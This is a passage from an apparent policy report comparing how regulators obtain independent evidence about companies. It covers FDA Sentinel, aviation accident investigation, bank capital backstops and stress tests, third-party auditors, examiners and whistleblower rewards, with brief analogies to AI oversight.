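The blood thinner dabigatran shows that a query can both correct adverse event reports and mislead. The FDA approved the drug in October 2010 as an alternative to warfarin for patients with an irregular heartbeat. The agency soon received many reports of serious and fatal bleeding. But all blood thinners cause bleeding, and doctors had little reason to report a bleed on warfarin, which they had prescribed for decades.

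The FDA used Sentinel's pilot version to compare bleeding rates among new users of warfarin and dabigatran. The program found patients who had recently started either drug, counted hospital admissions for bleeding in the gut or brain, and divided by the number of days at risk. If one insurer returned 6 bleeds in 300,000 days and another 10 in 700,000, for example, the combined rate would be 1.6 per 100,000 days, and neither insurer would have disclosed a patient's record. In November 2012 the FDA reported that the rate was 1.8 to 2.6 times as high for new users of warfarin as for new users of dabigatran.

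The first independent query of insurance records suggested that the many reports of bleeding on dabigatran reflected doctors' reporting habits. But the analysis did not properly adjust for differences between the patients, and doctors may have given dabigatran to people who were less likely to bleed. In 2014 the FDA completed a more careful comparison of over 134,000 Medicare patients. Those on dabigatran had about a third as much bleeding in the brain as those on warfarin, but 28% more major bleeding in the gut. The sponsor's large trial had already found more gut bleeding at the higher dose before approval. On that point the company's evidence was right and the first query was misleading, because only the trial assigned drugs to patients at random.

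### How often Sentinel can replace a company's study

Before the FDA can require a company to study a serious risk after approval, it must decide whether adverse event reports and Sentinel would be enough. By the end of 2024 it had judged Sentinel sufficient for 26 serious risks from 11 drugs, and had finished assessing 16 of those risks. In one case it used Sentinel to study serious infections in patients taking Stelara for Crohn's disease, and concluded that the label already covered the risk adequately.

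Between 2022 and 2024, the FDA judged Sentinel insufficient for 134 safety concerns. In such cases, the agency usually has to rely on the sponsor for data again. The 2007 law lets the FDA fine companies that do not complete the studies they agreed to, but it had never fined one when *Transnational pharmacogovernance* appeared.

Sentinel's main weakness is that most of its data come from insurance claims, which are filed to get bills paid. The Sentinel Operations Center lists the reasons Sentinel fell short. The list leaves out certain pregnancy-related concerns and sometimes gives several reasons for one concern. For 60 concerns, the data lacked clinical details such as laboratory results. For 43, the diagnosis codes could not identify the condition well enough. For 25, follow-up was too short, mostly because cancers can take years to appear. For nine, the FDA needed information about medicines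 bought without a prescription.

Some studies of heart risks also needed records of deaths outside hospital, which Sentinel lacked. This is a serious gap in a system that Vioxx helped to inspire, since about 27% of the heart cases in the Kaiser study were fatal. In 2024 Sentinel linked its data from Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, to the national register of deaths, which should help.

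Sentinel is also better at measuring a suspected harm than at discovering a new one. The FDA now uses it to screen many diagnoses at once for unexpected patterns. By the end of 2024 this had produced two statistically significant alerts, and the agency decided that neither needed a full evaluation. Suspicions usually come from other sources, such as a published case report of dangerously low blood sugar in a baby taking the beta-blocker nadolol. The FDA used Sentinel to examine how often this happened in children on beta-blockers, and then approved new warnings on the labels.

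Minutes of a meeting between the FDA and drug companies (FDA, 2025) record 784 Sentinel analyses since 2016, which contributed to 12 labelling changes and one product withdrawal. Analyses that find no problem can also be useful, because they can spare patients an unnecessary warning. But a reassuring result is reliable only to the extent that the claims data can show the harm.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

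On March 11, 2026, the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), which is replacing FAERS and its equivalents for other products. Each year, the old databases received about 6 million reports and cost about $37 million to run, according to the FDA. AEMS publishes reports in real time instead of quarterly, so outsiders can look for patterns sooner.

AEMS does not make the FDA less dependent on manufacturers, because companies' reporting duties remain the same (Morgan Lewis, *Adverse Events Centralized*, 2026). Lakhan (2026), in *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Monitoring*, examined the public dashboard on its first day and found 32.8 million reports, 38.5% of which did not give the patient's age. The dashboard also counted manufacturers' submissions in the healthcare professional category. This is a step backwards, because readers can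 no longer easily see how much of the evidence came through companies.

The FDA also plans to replace Sentinel's distributed design. Under Sentinel 3.0, all the data would sit on one central platform and FDA staff would run analyses themselves, according to the agency's November minutes (FDA, 2025). This should give the agency more control over the questions it studies. The FDA is considering hiring a single contractor to acquire and license the data, according to GovernmentContracts.us' *Sentinel 3.0_2026 Updated Market Research* (2026). That contractor would affect which data reach the FDA, so the agency would need to know whether it also sold data or services to drug companies. In March 2026, the FDA awarded Harvard Pilgrim a bridge contract worth up to $31.7 million over 18 months to keep the current system running.

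Drug companies help pay for Sentinel through fees that fund part of the FDA's drug work, and the agency negotiates the terms of those fees with them every five years. In the latest talks, the FDA asked for money to maintain Sentinel but not to expand it. The companies wanted more access to the data and more explanation of why the FDA had found Sentinel insufficient, according to minutes from December 2025 (FDA, 2025). In January 2026, the two sides discussed letting companies propose safety questions (FDA, 2026). The FDA released the proposed agreement for 2028 to 2032 in August 2026, according to *PDUFA VIII* (Eglovitch, 2026).

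The companies have some reason to want a capable Sentinel, since each risk it can assess may save them the cost of a study. They told the FDA they expected it to replace more of their studies as it matured. But the arrangement gives them a say in the budget of a system that is supposed to be independent of them.

### Flight recorders and accident investigators

Aviation has a more independent source of data in the two flight recorders that airliners carry. One stores measurements such as speed, altitude and the position of the controls, and the other stores sound from the cockpit. After an accident in the US, investigators read the recorders in their own laboratory, so the manufacturer cannot choose which data they see.

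The investigators work for the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). In the 1970s, Congress separated it from the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, so that it could investigate the regulator's mistakes as well as the industry's. The NTSB cannot make rules. It issues recommendations, which the FAA must respond to but can reject.

Investigators can find failures that a manufacturer's certification work missed. In 1991 a United Airlines 737 crashed at Colorado Springs, killing 25 people, and in 1994 a USAir 737 crashed near Pittsburgh, killing 132. Boeing suggested that the USAir pilots might have pressed the wrong rudder pedal. Tests in 1996, in which Boeing's engineers took part, showed that a jammed valve could move the rudder opposite to the pilot's command. In 1999, about 30 years after the 737 began carrying passengers, the NTSB concluded that this had probably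 caused the USAir crash, and the FAA later ordered a redesign. After the Lion Air crash of a 737 MAX, investigators learned from the flight recorder within weeks how MCAS behaved with a faulty sensor.

The rudder investigation took more than four years partly because neither aircraft's recorder tracked the rudder's position. Someone has to decide in advance what to record, so the data may contain little evidence of a cause that nobody expected.

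The NTSB lets manufacturers and airlines join an investigation as parties and supply specialists, but it excludes them from its final analysis. RAND researchers who studied the board in 1999 warned that these companies had a conflict of interest because they also had lawsuits to defend.

Independent evidence may show what failed without showing why. After the door plug blew out of a 737 MAX in January 2024, the cockpit voice recorder, which kept only two hours of sound, recorded over the accident. Investigators established from the wreckage that four bolts were missing. They needed Boeing's factory records to learn who had left the bolts out, but Boeing had no record of the work.

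### Confidential reports from crews

Crews can report a hazard before it causes an accident. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way into Washington and hit a mountain, killing 92 people. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided a crash. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA's.

The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports in 1976. Its analysts, many of them retired pilots and controllers, read each report, call the writer if they need more detail, and remove anything that could identify the people involved. The FAA generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reported it to NASA within ten days. The waiver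 does not cover accidents or crimes.

NASA receives around 100,000 reports a year, and the manufacturer does not handle them. They can reveal a confusing procedure or a misleading cockpit display that looked acceptable in certification tests. Like FAERS, the programme depends on people choosing to report, so the number of reports does not show how often a problem occurs.

Regulators also have to analyse what they receive. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB examined existing records and found 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when an airliner and a helicopter near the airport had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 cases they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. The FAA had access to this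 information before the collision but had not acted on the pattern.

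## Limits that hold when the company's data are wrong

Accident investigators can read a rudder's movements from a flight recorder, but bank supervisors have to estimate the probability that a borrower will default, mostly from information the bank gives them. A supervisor that distrusts a bank's internal model can verify the model, replace it with one of its own, or limit how far the model can lower the capital requirement. Regulators tried all three after the 2008 crisis. The third is a backstop, meaning a limit that applies regardless of the company's data or models. It is the only one of the three that does not require the supervisor to know the correct estimate.

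### Verifying the models

The European Central Bank launched its review of banks' internal models in early 2016 and began on-site work in 2017. Its *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021) describes 200 investigations at 65 banks, which produced more than 5,800 findings of deficiencies, about 30% of them severe.

The ECB followed up with 253 formal decisions, some still in preparation when the report appeared. Of these, 74% contained at least one limitation, which restricts how a bank may use a model or corrects its output until the bank fixes the model. The ECB estimated that the limitations and approved model changes would raise the risk-weighted assets covered by the models by 12%, or about €275 billion. At the 8% international minimum for total capital, that increase would require about €22 billion more capital. The ECB said in its press release that the banks "held more risks than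 they previously estimated" (ECB, 2021).

Some of the errors were simple. In one of the ECB's hypothetical examples, a bank's yearly default rate falls from 5% in the first year (25 of 500 borrowers) to 2.3% in the seventh (55 of 2,400). European rules require the bank to average the seven yearly rates, which gives 3.1%. Investigators found several banks dividing total defaults by total borrowers instead. That gives 2.7%, because the later years, when the default rate was lower, had more borrowers and so count for more. The choice of period can matter more. In another example, the average default rate is 1.6% over 2005–17 but 0.8% over 2013–17, which leaves out the financial crisis.

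A bank could make either choice in good faith, and the ECB attributed some findings to unclear guidance and to differences in how national supervisors had read the rules. Unlike the German default data, the 12% increase does not show that the banks' errors tended to favour the banks, because the ECB imposed limitations where a model produced too little capital and had less reason to correct one that produced too much.

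The review took more than four years, but the ECB still could not examine every credit risk model. It chose those that covered the most lending or seemed to perform worst. It also had trouble with loans to large companies and other banks, because so few of these borrowers default. If a bank has 1,000 such borrowers, each with a 0.1% chance of defaulting in a year, it should expect five defaults over five years. Chance alone could easily produce anything from one to ten, so an honest estimate from these records, whether made by the bank or its supervisor, could be anywhere from 0.02% to 0.2%.

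For a number of these models, the ECB therefore imposed backstops on the bank's estimate of how much it would lose if a borrower defaulted. A backstop could multiply the bank's figure or set a minimum for it. International regulators had already decided in 2017 that banks should stop modelling these losses for some types of borrower.

### Replacing them with the regulator's own

During the financial crisis in 2009, the United States tried replacing banks' own loss estimates with supervisors' figures. InsuranceNewsNet's *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025), a speech by the Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr, describes how the Treasury and the Fed designed a test of the 19 most important banking and financial institutions. The banks first estimated what they would lose in a deep recession, and supervisors revised those estimates. The government then told ten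 of the banks to raise about $75 billion in total. Investors found the results credible partly because public money was available for any bank that could not raise its share.

The Fed later built its own models for the annual tests that Congress required from 2010. It applies them to detailed reports that the banks file on their loans, including the balance, the collateral and, for companies, the bank's own rating of the borrower. If the models project that a bank's capital would fall from 12% to 8.5% of risk-weighted assets in the hypothetical recession, the bank must hold a buffer of 3.5 percentage points, plus an allowance for dividends, on top of the minimum.

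A bank can no longer lower its projected losses by choosing an optimistic model, but the Fed still depends on the bank for the inputs. If the bank overstates the value of the houses behind its mortgages, the Fed's model will project losses that are too small. This is still an improvement, because it is much easier to prove that an input is wrong than that a modelling judgement is. An examiner can compare a recorded house value with an independent valuation, or one bank's rating of a company with another's.

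For years the Fed did not fully disclose its models because it worried that banks would use the details to "game the result", according to American Banker's *Fed proposal would publish full stress test models*. The banks objected that a secret calculation set a binding legal requirement, which jumped from year to year for reasons they could not check. Banking and business groups sued in December 2024. In a statement carried by Finadium's *Fed discloses stress test models and consults on transparency*, a plaintiff argued that flawed, undisclosed models had restricted credit and made it more expensive.

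The Fed conceded most of this. In its formal proposal, it invited comment on its models and on a permanent process for disclosing them (Federal Reserve, 2025). The Fed would publish the equations, coefficients and assumptions every year, according to PolicyRisk's *Fed to Spill Secrets on Bank Stress Tests* (2025). In February 2026 it kept the banks' existing buffers in place until 2027 to consider the comments before calculating new buffers (Federal Reserve, 2026). It still ran a stress test in 2026, mostly with the previous year's models (Federal Reserve, *Supervisory Stress Test Methodology*, 2026).

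The Fed's board adopted the changes by six votes to one on September 30, 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The Fed will seek public comment each year on the scenarios and on any material changes to the models. From 2028 it will average the two most recent results, so a bank with a projected fall of 3 points one year and 5 the next will have a buffer based on 4. The Fed expects these changes to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing the total, according to TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*. One change makes the test harder by subjecting banks with large trading businesses to two market shocks instead of one and counting whichever causes the larger loss.

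Barr cast the dissenting vote on the original proposal and opposed the final rules. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr (2025) predicted that disclosure would lead to gaming and less conservative models, and that the test would provide "illusory comfort". In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, Barr (2026) added that public comment would make the tests stagnate, and cited the frozen buffers as an example.

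Barr is probably right about gaming. Suppose the Fed's model treats two kinds of property loan alike, although one is riskier and pays more interest. A bank that has read the equations can switch to the riskier loans and earn more without needing more capital, and every figure it reports will be true. Secrecy only partly prevented this, since banks could learn something from each year's results. It also stopped outsiders from finding the Fed's mistakes, so the banks had a fair complaint. But averaging has a drawback that disclosure does not. In the example above, the bank needs a buffer of at least 5 points according to its latest result, but it will hold one based on 4.

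### The leverage ratio and the output floor

Regulators expect some of banks' risk models to be wrong, so they set backstops to limit the damage. One of the two main backstops in Basel III, the international standards agreed after the 2008 financial crisis, is the leverage ratio. This is a bank's capital divided by its total assets, with no adjustment for risk, and the international minimum is 3%. It is deliberately crude, like the thresholds in some AI laws that depend only on how much computing power a developer used to train a model.

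The output floor, which the Basel Committee agreed in 2017, limits how much a bank can reduce its capital requirement by using its own models. The bank calculates its risk-weighted assets twice, once with its models and once with the standard weights that regulators prescribe. The total used to set its capital requirement cannot be lower than 72.5% of the standard figure.

Consider a bank with €100 billion of assets. The weights below are illustrative.

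| Asset | Amount | Weight from the bank's model | Standard weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government bonds | €10 billion | 0% | 0% |
| Mortgages | €20 billion | 15% | 35% |
| Loans to companies | €70 billion | 50% | 100% |
| Risk-weighted total | | €38 billion | €77 billion |

The next table uses a 3% leverage ratio and a minimum of 6% of risk-weighted assets, leaving out buffers. The bank must meet the highest of the three figures. The last column shows the same bank after it replaces €30 billion of company loans with government bonds.

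| Requirement | Original bank | Bank with more bonds |
|---|---|---|
| Bank's own model | €2.28 billion | €1.38 billion |
| Output floor (72.5% of the standard figure) | €3.35 billion | €2.04 billion |
| Leverage ratio | €3.00 billion | €3.00 billion |

The output floor binds for the original bank. If the bank lowered its model's weight for company loans from 50% to 40%, the model's figure would fall by €420 million, but the bank would still need €3.35 billion of capital. It therefore has no reason, at least for capital purposes, to make the model more optimistic. The drawback is that a bank whose company loans are safe enough to justify the 40% weight must still hold the same amount of capital.

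The leverage ratio is the binding capital requirement for the bank with more bonds. It would have helped at UBS, where staff considered $50 billion of super senior mortgage securities "VaR neutral" (adding nothing to value-at-risk). The leverage ratio counts assets in full, so at 3% those securities would have added about $1.5 billion to the bank's required capital, whatever the VaR model showed.

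Backstops still use company data, though the data are simpler. The output floor depends on the bank putting each loan in the right category, and the leverage ratio depends on its accounts. In 2008 Lehman Brothers made its leverage look lower by temporarily moving about $50 billion of assets off its balance sheet at the end of a quarter. It exchanged securities for cash, promised to buy them back within days, and recorded the deals as sales.

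### Whether simple ratios predict failure

Haldane and Madouros (2012), then both at the Bank of England, argued that a measure that ignores risk can predict bank failures better than one that accounts for it. They compared a regulator trying to catch a crisis with a dog catching a Frisbee, which uses a rule of thumb and no physics. In their sample of about 100 of the world's largest banks just before the financial crisis, the leverage ratio, which ignores risk, helped predict which banks would fail, but the risk-weighted ratio did not, at least to a statistically significant degree.

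The reason is partly statistical. A complicated model has many quantities to estimate, so when data are scarce it will treat chance events in the past as lasting patterns. A rule with nothing to estimate avoids that mistake but ignores information that might have helped. In 2021 Aikman et al., a team that included Bank of England researchers, found in simulations that simpler methods were more likely to outperform complex ones when data were limited and extreme losses were relatively common. Both conditions apply to banking crises. The team also found that leverage and the ratio of loans to deposits often predicted failures among large banks in several countries better than more complex measures did.

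The results are less clear for small banks. In *Predicting bank failures*, Yang examined 417 failures between 2008 and 2012 and found that the leverage ratio was the better predictor for large banks, while both ratios mattered for smaller ones. This fits the concern about internal models, which mostly large banks use, but large banks also differ from small ones in other ways. The industry disputes the finding even for large banks. In American Banker's *Setting the record straight on why leverage ratio must change*, The Clearing House, which large banks own, cited its own comparison of the two ratios as evidence of the leverage ratio's flaws.

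Before the crisis, many large banks outside the United States had no leverage requirement, so they had little reason to make their leverage ratios look good. The ratio may also predict failure less well now that they have to meet a requirement.

The main objection to the leverage ratio is that it encourages banks to buy riskier assets. For example, the bank with more bonds already needs €3 billion of capital because of the leverage ratio. It could therefore exchange about €22 billion of its bonds for company loans, which pay more interest, before the output floor required any more capital.

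Banks do seem to take more risk when the leverage ratio constrains them, but only a little more. Grill, Lang and Smith, in *The Leverage Ratio, Risk Taking and Bank Stability*, studied a large sample of EU banks and concluded that the added capital more than made up for the added risk, so highly leveraged banks became less likely to fail. Acosta-Smith, Grill and Lang (2018), in *The leverage ratio, risk-taking and bank stability*, estimated that constrained banks increased their risk-weighted assets by 1.5 to 2.5% of total assets. For the bank in the example, that would be €1.5 billion to €2.5 billion, far less than it could add.

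This evidence supports using a leverage ratio alongside risk-weighted requirements, not instead of them. Buckmann, Gallego Marquez and colleagues (2021) explain Basel III as a set of tools that each address a different weakness. The leverage ratio may constrain a bank that manipulates its risk weights, and the risk-weighted requirements will constrain a bank that buys riskier assets because the leverage ratio treats all assets alike.

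### The rules in 2026

The European Union's output floor started at 50% in January 2025, is 55% in 2026 and will reach 72.5% in 2030, though some concessions will last longer. Britain plans to introduce its version in January 2027. Most European banks therefore still have room to lower their capital requirements by using their own models.

The United States has had a stricter backstop. Its largest banks must calculate their capital requirements with both the standard weights and their own models, then use the higher result, as Moore & Van Allen's *Capital Recalibration* explains. This in effect sets a floor at 100% of the standard requirement.

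In March 2026 US regulators proposed to end this double calculation and replace internal models with standard methods for credit and operational risk (RegAlert, 2026). Banks could still model trading risk, but only with supervisors' approval and for trading desks whose models were good enough (Simpson Thacher, *Basel III Endgame Evolution*, 2026). This would remove the incentive to understate default probabilities in order to hold less capital.

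A backstop can also fail if the regulator sets it too low. The US leverage requirement for the largest banks was once about twice the international minimum, but regulators relaxed it in November 2025 after years of industry complaints. The advocacy group Better Markets has sued over the new capital proposal, accusing Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, of secretly meeting the heads of large banks to manipulate the rules. The Fed and Bowman asked the court to dismiss the case as premature because the rules were still pending (Perera, 2026, *Fed Says Better Markets' Capital Rule Bias Suit Is Premature*). Bowman has told a House committee that she expects to complete the rules soon (Capital, *Fed, banka sermayesi kurallarını yakında nihai hale getirmeyi planlıyor*).

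## Independent people inside the process: examiners, auditors and whistleblowers

A leverage ratio needs no risk model, but it still relies on the bank's accounts, and somebody has to check that those are accurate. Auditors, government examiners and a company's own employees can all do this. How far to trust them depends on who chooses the checker, who pays, what the checker may see, who may publish the findings, and how a harsh finding affects the checker's career.

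The table compares four kinds of checker on these five questions. The Gujarat auditors measured pollution from factories in western India. Rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Enron was an American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding much of its debt.

| | Gujarat auditor | US bank examiner | Rating agency before 2008 | Enron's auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
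| Who chooses? | Factory | Government | Bond's issuer | Enron |
| Who pays? | Factory | Government | Issuer | Enron |
| What may the checker see? | The site, on about three days a year | Almost all records and staff | Mainly what the issuer supplies | Accounts, records and staff |
| Who may publish? | Regulator receives the report | Government, which keeps most findings secret | Agency | Auditor, as an opinion on the accounts |
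| What can a harsh finding cost? | The client | Superiors' support, or a later job at a bank | The issuer's business | The client |

### The randomised trial in Gujarat

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court made factories with high pollution potential submit an audit every year. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and the state regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while doing one properly at a textile factory would have cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

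Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year trial they ran with the regulator to test a different system. It covered all 473 plants eligible for these audits in two industrial regions. They randomly assigned 233 plants to the new system and left 240 in the old one.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually about ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

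Near the end of the trial, the colleges checked a sample of plants in the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the colleges found that 59% did. Of the auditors' readings, 73% fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with only 19% of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

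The new system cut this false reporting by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them, so incompetence cannot explain the false reports.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than the other plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The size of the effect is uncertain, because capping the most extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14, though the researchers had reason to think those readings were genuine.

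The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, probably because honest audits gave a plant little reason to clean up unless it expected a serious penalty. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded it by less than 50%.

The researchers tested the changes as a package, so they could not tell which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to receive a bonus for accuracy, which suggests that the bonus helped, but there was no randomised comparison for that step. The old system's three-year limit on how long an auditor could work for the same plant had not kept auditors honest, presumably because a plant could replace one lenient auditor with another. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated the cost of the reform at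 $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300.

### What Indian factories can show about complex technology

Pollution is much easier to audit than the safety of an aircraft. The law sets a limit for particles in smoke, there is a standard way to measure them, and a second team can repeat the measurement within days. But two competent engineers may honestly disagree about whether a flight-control system is safe. If their pay depended on agreeing with a second opinion, they might give the conventional answer.

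Random assignment is also harder when few people are qualified and each needs months to learn a design. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when they have to learn a client's books. Competent professionals changed their reports when someone else chose and paid them, and this evidence about motives applies more widely than the details of the scheme. Regulators could also spot-check the repeatable parts of a complex assessment, for example by rerunning a simulator test or recalculating a bank's default rates.

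### Ratings and audits that companies buy

Before 2008, banks that issued mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities, and could take their business elsewhere. Congress's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated AAA in 2006 later lost that rating. UBS had relied on such ratings.

Two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite suggest that payment affected rating agencies' judgments, though the agencies may also have made an honest mistake about house prices. Griffin and Tang (2011) found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged mortgage-related securities more accurately than its business-oriented ratings team. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency appeared to have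 more business at stake.

Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had far better access to the company than the rating agencies did, including permanent offices in Enron's headquarters. When Carl Bass, an Andersen accounting specialist, objected to Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen removed him from the work. Enron had paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for services other than the audit. More information might have helped the rating agencies, but Andersen already knew enough to object and still gave way to its client.

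In 2002 Congress created a body to inspect and fine auditors, and restricted the other services auditors could sell to the companies they audited. Three former chairmen of the SEC, the US securities regulator, had recommended making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it. Companies still hire and pay their own auditors, so the main conflict of interest remains.

### Bank examiners

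Government examiners avoid that conflict because the bank does not hire them or pay them directly. At the largest banks, resident examiners supervise one institution continuously. They are a precedent for embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside an AI developer.

*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) describes how the work of US bank examiners has changed. Examiners used to judge the quality of a bank's loans on a particular date, typically once a year. Since the 1990s they have paid more attention to how banks manage risk. They meet managers, read internal reports and compare each bank with others. They give each bank a confidential rating from 1 to 5 and can order it to correct a weakness by a deadline, usually without telling the public. If the bank does not comply, supervisors can announce formal action, fine it, or restrict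 its growth and dividends.

A US bank can partly choose its supervisor by switching between a national and a state charter. A study by Marcelo Rezende (2011), cited by Hirtle and colleagues, found that banks that switched typically received a better rating from their new supervisor.

### Whether closer supervision reduces risk

Supervisors spend more time on risky banks, so a simple comparison could make supervision look harmful. Hirtle and colleagues avoided this problem by using the Federal Reserve's division of the country into 12 districts. The largest banks in each district get extra attention, even after allowing for their size and complexity. A bank near the top of one district can therefore get more attention than a very similar bank that ranks much lower in another.

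The more closely supervised banks had 15% to 25% fewer bad loans as a share of their lending. A 20% increase in supervisory hours was associated with a 9% to 10% fall in the volatility of earnings. The banks were no less profitable and did not grow significantly more slowly. Hirtle and colleagues could not observe which supervisory actions mattered, or rule out hidden differences between the banks. All three worked for the New York Fed, which supervises banks, but their comparison is careful.

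A sudden loss of supervisors in 1983 is stronger evidence of cause and effect. *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018) studied savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which took deposits and mainly made home loans. The office that supervised thrifts in Texas and four neighbouring states moved from Little Rock to Dallas, for reasons unrelated to the thrifts' condition. Of the 48 employees in its supervision division, 37 resigned rather than move. Most of the rest were clerical staff, which left two field supervisors for almost 500 thrifts.

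Kandrac and Schlusche compared the federally chartered thrifts with thrifts elsewhere under the same federal rules. Thrifts that had lost their supervisors increased their risky property investments by about 7% of assets. They also grew faster and used accounting tricks to make their capital look larger. More of them later failed, and the failures cost taxpayers more, partly because supervisors took longer to close insolvent thrifts. Commercial banks in the same region, which had a different supervisor, showed no such pattern, so the local economy is an unlikely explanation.

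Kandrac and Schlusche reported in a presentation that the national authority brought in 250 supervisors and examiners from other districts for six weeks in 1986. In an earlier version of their paper, they reported that the extra risk-taking stopped after outside staff arrived. This is good evidence that supervision prevents some reckless lending, but it comes from a near-total collapse of supervision just after Congress had let thrifts make riskier investments. The evidence does not show how much one more examiner would add at a modern bank. The thrift supervisors visited from outside, so the study did not test whether examiners should be resident.

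### Deference at the New York Fed

Resident examiners depend on a bank's staff for explanations and see them constantly, which can make challenging them awkward. In 2009 William Dudley, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked the Columbia finance professor David Beim why the New York Fed had failed to catch the financial crisis. Dudley gave him unlimited access, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014).

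Beim's report described examiners who deferred too much to banks and were afraid to contradict their own bosses. Senior staff pushed for consensus, which weakened the examiners' findings. One employee reported seeing capture set in within three weeks of starting the job. Beim recommended hiring people who would speak up and encouraging them to do so.

The New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra in 2011 to examine Goldman Sachs, and she secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings and conversations. She said her superiors pressed her to change a finding that Goldman lacked an adequate conflict-of-interest policy, then fired her for refusing. The New York Fed denied this, and the courts rejected her lawsuit on legal grounds. The recordings show some cautious supervision but do not establish why she lost her job.

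Beim relied largely on interviews at one institution, so his report cannot show how much risk the deference caused. The report is also consistent with the finding that closer supervision makes banks safer, since even a deferential examiner may prevent some bad decisions. But government pay and full access did not make examiners independent of their own managers.

### Moving between regulator and industry

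An examiner who hopes to work for a bank may go easy on it, or may try to impress it with tough, expert work. The evidence is mixed. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) found that credit analysts gave inflated ratings to companies that later hired them. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) found that more US bank supervisors left for the industry when enforcement was strict. This suggests that banks value supervisors who understand demanding rules, though it does not rule out favours in individual cases.

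A complete ban on examiners taking jobs at banks could make it harder for regulators to recruit specialists. US law instead makes certain senior examiners wait a year before working for a bank they supervised. This addresses the most direct conflict of interest, but an examiner can still hope for a job at another bank.

### Rewards and protection for whistleblowers

A company that hides a result needs everyone who knows about it to stay silent. Suppose ten employees know, and each has an independent 1% chance of telling the regulator. The chance that at least one does is about 10%. If a reward raises each employee's chance to 5%, the chance of exposure rises to about 40%. If hiding the result is worth $20 million, the penalty needed to deter it falls from about $200 million to $50 million.

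The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects when their original information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. The money comes from a fund financed by penalties on violators. The SEC can increase an award if the whistleblower also used the company's internal reporting system, and can reduce it if they took part in the violation or waited too long to report it. The reduction for delay discourages employees from letting a fraud grow in the hope of a larger reward.

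The SEC awarded more than $60 million to 48 whistleblowers in the year to September 2025 (SEC, *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025*, 2026), down from over $255 million to 47 the year before (SEC, *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024*, 2024). Advocates quoted in Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments* warn that continued denials of awards will discourage reporting. But a few large cases can change the annual total, so one low year does not prove that the SEC has become less generous.

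Rewards also create work for the agency. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in 2025, but two people sent about 12,000 of them. It refused awards to 275 people and barred five from the programme. These figures don't measure whether the programme deters fraud.

Health-care fraud provides better evidence that rewards work. The False Claims Act lets a private person sue a company that has defrauded the government and receive 15% to 30% of the proceeds. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies. Employees exposed 41% of the cases in health care, where such rewards were widely available, and 14% in other industries, though other differences between the industries may explain some of the gap. *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?* (Jetson Leder-Luis) estimated that whistleblower cases with $1.9 billion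 in settlements deterred nearly $19 billion of improper Medicare spending.

Dyck and colleagues also found that 82% of the employees named in their cases said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed. Members of Boeing's unit feared similar consequences if they reported pressure. US law lets many whistleblowers sue for reinstatement and back pay, but a lawsuit can take years and cannot make another company hire them. A large reward may compensate for a ruined career, but only if the case succeeds.

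The SEC pays only for information about violations of the law. A Boeing engineer who told the FAA about the 2012 simulator test would have had no comparable claim to a reward, because Boeing had no clear duty to disclose the test. Regulators would have to require disclosure of such results before they could reward employees for reporting that a company had hidden them.

### Penalties for false statements

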